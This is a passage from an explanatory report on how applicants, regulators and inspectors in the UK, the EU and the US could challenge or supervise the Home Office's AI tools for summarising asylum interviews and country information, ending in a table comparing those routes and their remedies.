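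The Home Office is in a similar position because its suppliers keep their training data secret and its pilot was too small to compare results for most nationalities. The barristers could emphasise this more. They put more weight on the department's failure to publish its equality assessment, although an unpublished assessment may still be adequate. A claim based on *Bridges* would also have limits. Equality law has exceptions for immigration, and a court might only declare that the department had to do a better assessment. After *Bridges*, South Wales Police resumed using facial recognition.

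A government spokesperson replied that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and will support trained officials, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, a repost of an Independent article. The barristers had not accused the government of letting AI decide claims.

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes Open Rights Group as saying that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by applicants. In October 2026, WIRED described six months of work by the group, which involved 11 parliamentary questions, two letters from ministers and 10 requests for records. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), mentions no court claim. The Home Office's secrecy may be part of the reason, since applicants can hardly complain about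 a tool they haven't been told about.

### What data protection regulators can do

An applicant can complain to a regulator for free and without a lawyer. Britain's regulator, the ICO, can demand information, inspect how an organisation uses data, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million. It can't grant asylum or overturn a refusal.

The ICO's most relevant action against the Home Office concerns border records. According to its *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the department introduced a new system, Helios, in October 2024 that left staff unable to correct mistakes themselves and with no dedicated way to report them. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the team that had handled corrections under the old system, but it could no longer change the records. The ICO says the department set up a temporary reporting system in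 October 2025. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Because of the errors, officials had wrongly detained people for extra checks.

The case supports the data protection argument in the legal opinion, because the ICO found that the Home Office had broken the accuracy rules partly by having no effective way to correct mistakes. It also suggests that staff may not know how to report errors, which would be another explanation for the few reports in the ACS feedback inbox.

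In November 2026, two years after the problem began, the ICO issued a reprimand, a public criticism that carries no fine. The ICO has sometimes been more forceful. In March 2024, it ordered the Home Office to improve its policies on data from a pilot that had put GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants, and warned the department not to do the same again. By then, the department had stopped tagging people under the pilot.

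Since 2022, the ICO has reserved fines on public bodies for the most serious cases. Its argument is reasonable, because a fine on the Home Office moves money from one part of the government to another. EU law lets each member state decide whether its regulator may fine public authorities. Germany largely rules out such fines, but Greece's regulator fined the migration ministry €175,000 in 2024 over surveillance and entry systems in its reception centres for asylum applicants. This is a small sum for a ministry, so an order to stop using a system is usually a more serious threat.

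The ICO also enforces freedom of information law, which could help others to bring a case. It sided with the Home Office over the evaluation of the pilots, but according to Bot Mutiny it is now investigating the department's refusal to say how staff use ACS and APS and what training they received. It has also received findings from Open Rights Group and the Public Law Project, a legal charity. An order to disclose the information wouldn't settle whether the tools are lawful, but it would give the group's lawyers some of the evidence they lack.

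### Supervision under the AI Act and in the United States

From December 2027, EU countries will also be able to enforce the AI Act's rules on high-risk asylum tools. Each country must appoint a market surveillance authority to check whether systems comply. For asylum, this must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. Anyone can complain to it, including an applicant, a caseworker or a charity.

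The authority can demand documents, test a system and order its withdrawal. If an asylum office developed the tool itself, the technical documents stay on the office's premises and only officials with security clearance may see them. The authority can still investigate, but an applicant who has complained is unlikely to learn much about what it found. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, but again lets each country decide how far the fines apply to public bodies.

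These powers will depend heavily on how a tool is classified. For a dialect report, the authority could ask whether caseworkers were trained and allowed to disagree with it. If a tool that summarises interviews is exempt because its task is considered neutral and preparatory, the oversight duties don't apply unless the authority successfully challenges the exemption. Otherwise, it would have no oversight duty to enforce if caseworkers stopped reading the transcripts.

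In the United States, federal agencies largely supervise themselves. The chief AI officer who can waive a safeguard works for the agency that wants to use the tool. The OMB memorandum provides no appeal against a waiver for people whose cases the tool affects. They can still challenge the decision under ordinary immigration law, but, as in a British appeal, the judge can correct the result without anyone examining the tool.

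### The borders inspector

Britain's borders inspector has the powers best suited to finding out whether caseworkers read the evidence. He can examine files, interview staff and survey whole units without waiting for a complaint. His remit covers decision-making procedure, consistency between officials and the country information the Home Office publishes. But he can only report and recommend. The Home Secretary lays his reports before Parliament and can remove passages on grounds such as national security.

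The Home Office usually accepts the inspectorate's recommendations, but that doesn't always lead to much change. In 2021 the inspectorate asked it to publish a standard for how long asylum decisions should take, and repeated the request in 2023. The Home Office had still not published one when inspectors returned in 2025. In 2023 the inspectorate also told it to meet its target of checking 3.5% of cases. The Home Office accepted this recommendation, closed it in November 2024 and later cut the target to 2% for decisions.

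Apart from the staff survey, Tuckett's report of June 2026 has only one paragraph on AI, which covers APS and the misuse of chatbots. EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* notes that the Home Office accepted all three of his recommendations in full, but they concern culture, quality and feedback, and none mentions AI. Tuckett has also made his reports much shorter and wants inspections to be more collaborative. These changes may persuade managers to act on his advice, but outsiders will have less detail to help them judge whether managers have done so.

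Alsherif and Deen want the inspector to investigate the tools independently, and the Home Office to suspend them and provide remedies for applicants they have affected. They also want the inspector's advisory group on country information to consider how AI is used to summarise that information. AI may already have helped to write the notes that APS summarises. EIN reports that Robert Karl, an academic who reviewed the Home Office's note on Colombia for the inspectorate, found a link in it that had come through ChatGPT. He thought the sources were generally good and AI had been used sparingly, but asked for more transparency.

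According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported in October 2026 that the inspectorate was considering inspecting the asylum tools. Open Rights Group said the inspectorate had asked it for information while choosing topics for the next year. The inspectorate said it knew of the concerns but would not confirm the subject before publishing its plan. The Home Office replied that the tools "cannot be used in isolation".

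An inspection could test that reply. Inspectors could take 100 refusals, compare each ACS summary with the transcript, and check whether any faults in the summary were carried into the refusal letter. They would also need to ask how long caseworkers spend on a transcript when they are behind on their targets. Ministers have already told Parliament that the department requires staff to read everything, so an inspection that only confirmed this requirement would add no new information.

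Their report might still come late. Tuckett's inspection began in June 2025, and its report came out a year later. If an inspection of AI began in spring 2027 and took as long, its report would appear about two years after ACS went live. The tool might also have changed by then. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January, and if this includes the version behind ACS, the Home Office will have to switch to another model. The department could then say any bad findings were out of date, and nobody would know whether the new model was better until someone tested it.

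### Routes, burdens and remedies

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What it can achieve | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum appeal (UK) | A refused applicant, unless the claim is certified as clearly unfounded | That removal would breach the Refugee Convention, humanitarian protection rules or human rights | Protection for the applicant; no order about the tool | A judge could not trace a country note cited against a Moroccan woman |
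| Judicial review of one decision | An applicant, usually only if there is no appeal | A legal error that could have changed the result | A fresh decision | In *Haghshenas*, the officer's decision defeated the complaint about software |
| Challenge to a whole system | Affected people and, in Britain, campaign groups | An unlawful feature or risk common to many cases | A declaration, an end to the practice or, rarely, large payments | The UK withdrew its visa tool; Germany's court restricted phone searches; Australia repaid Robodebt |
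| Data protection complaint | Anyone whose data the authority uses | A breach such as inaccurate data, whatever the result of the claim | Correction, a reprimand, an order or sometimes a fine | The ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios |
| AI Act complaint | Anyone, from December 2027 | That a high-risk system breaks the Act, or that its exemption is wrong | Changes to the system or its withdrawal; fines if national law allows | The asylum rules do not apply yet |
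| US agency safeguards | The agency and OMB; applicants have no direct role | That a high-impact tool lacks a safeguard and has no waiver | An end to the tool's use | The agency's own chief AI officer can grant waivers |
| Borders inspection (UK) | The inspector, on his own initiative or at the Home Secretary's request | Nothing in advance; he gathers his own evidence | Published recommendations that do not bind the Home Office | The 2026 report found misuse of chatbots; WIRED reports that an AI inspection is under consideration |
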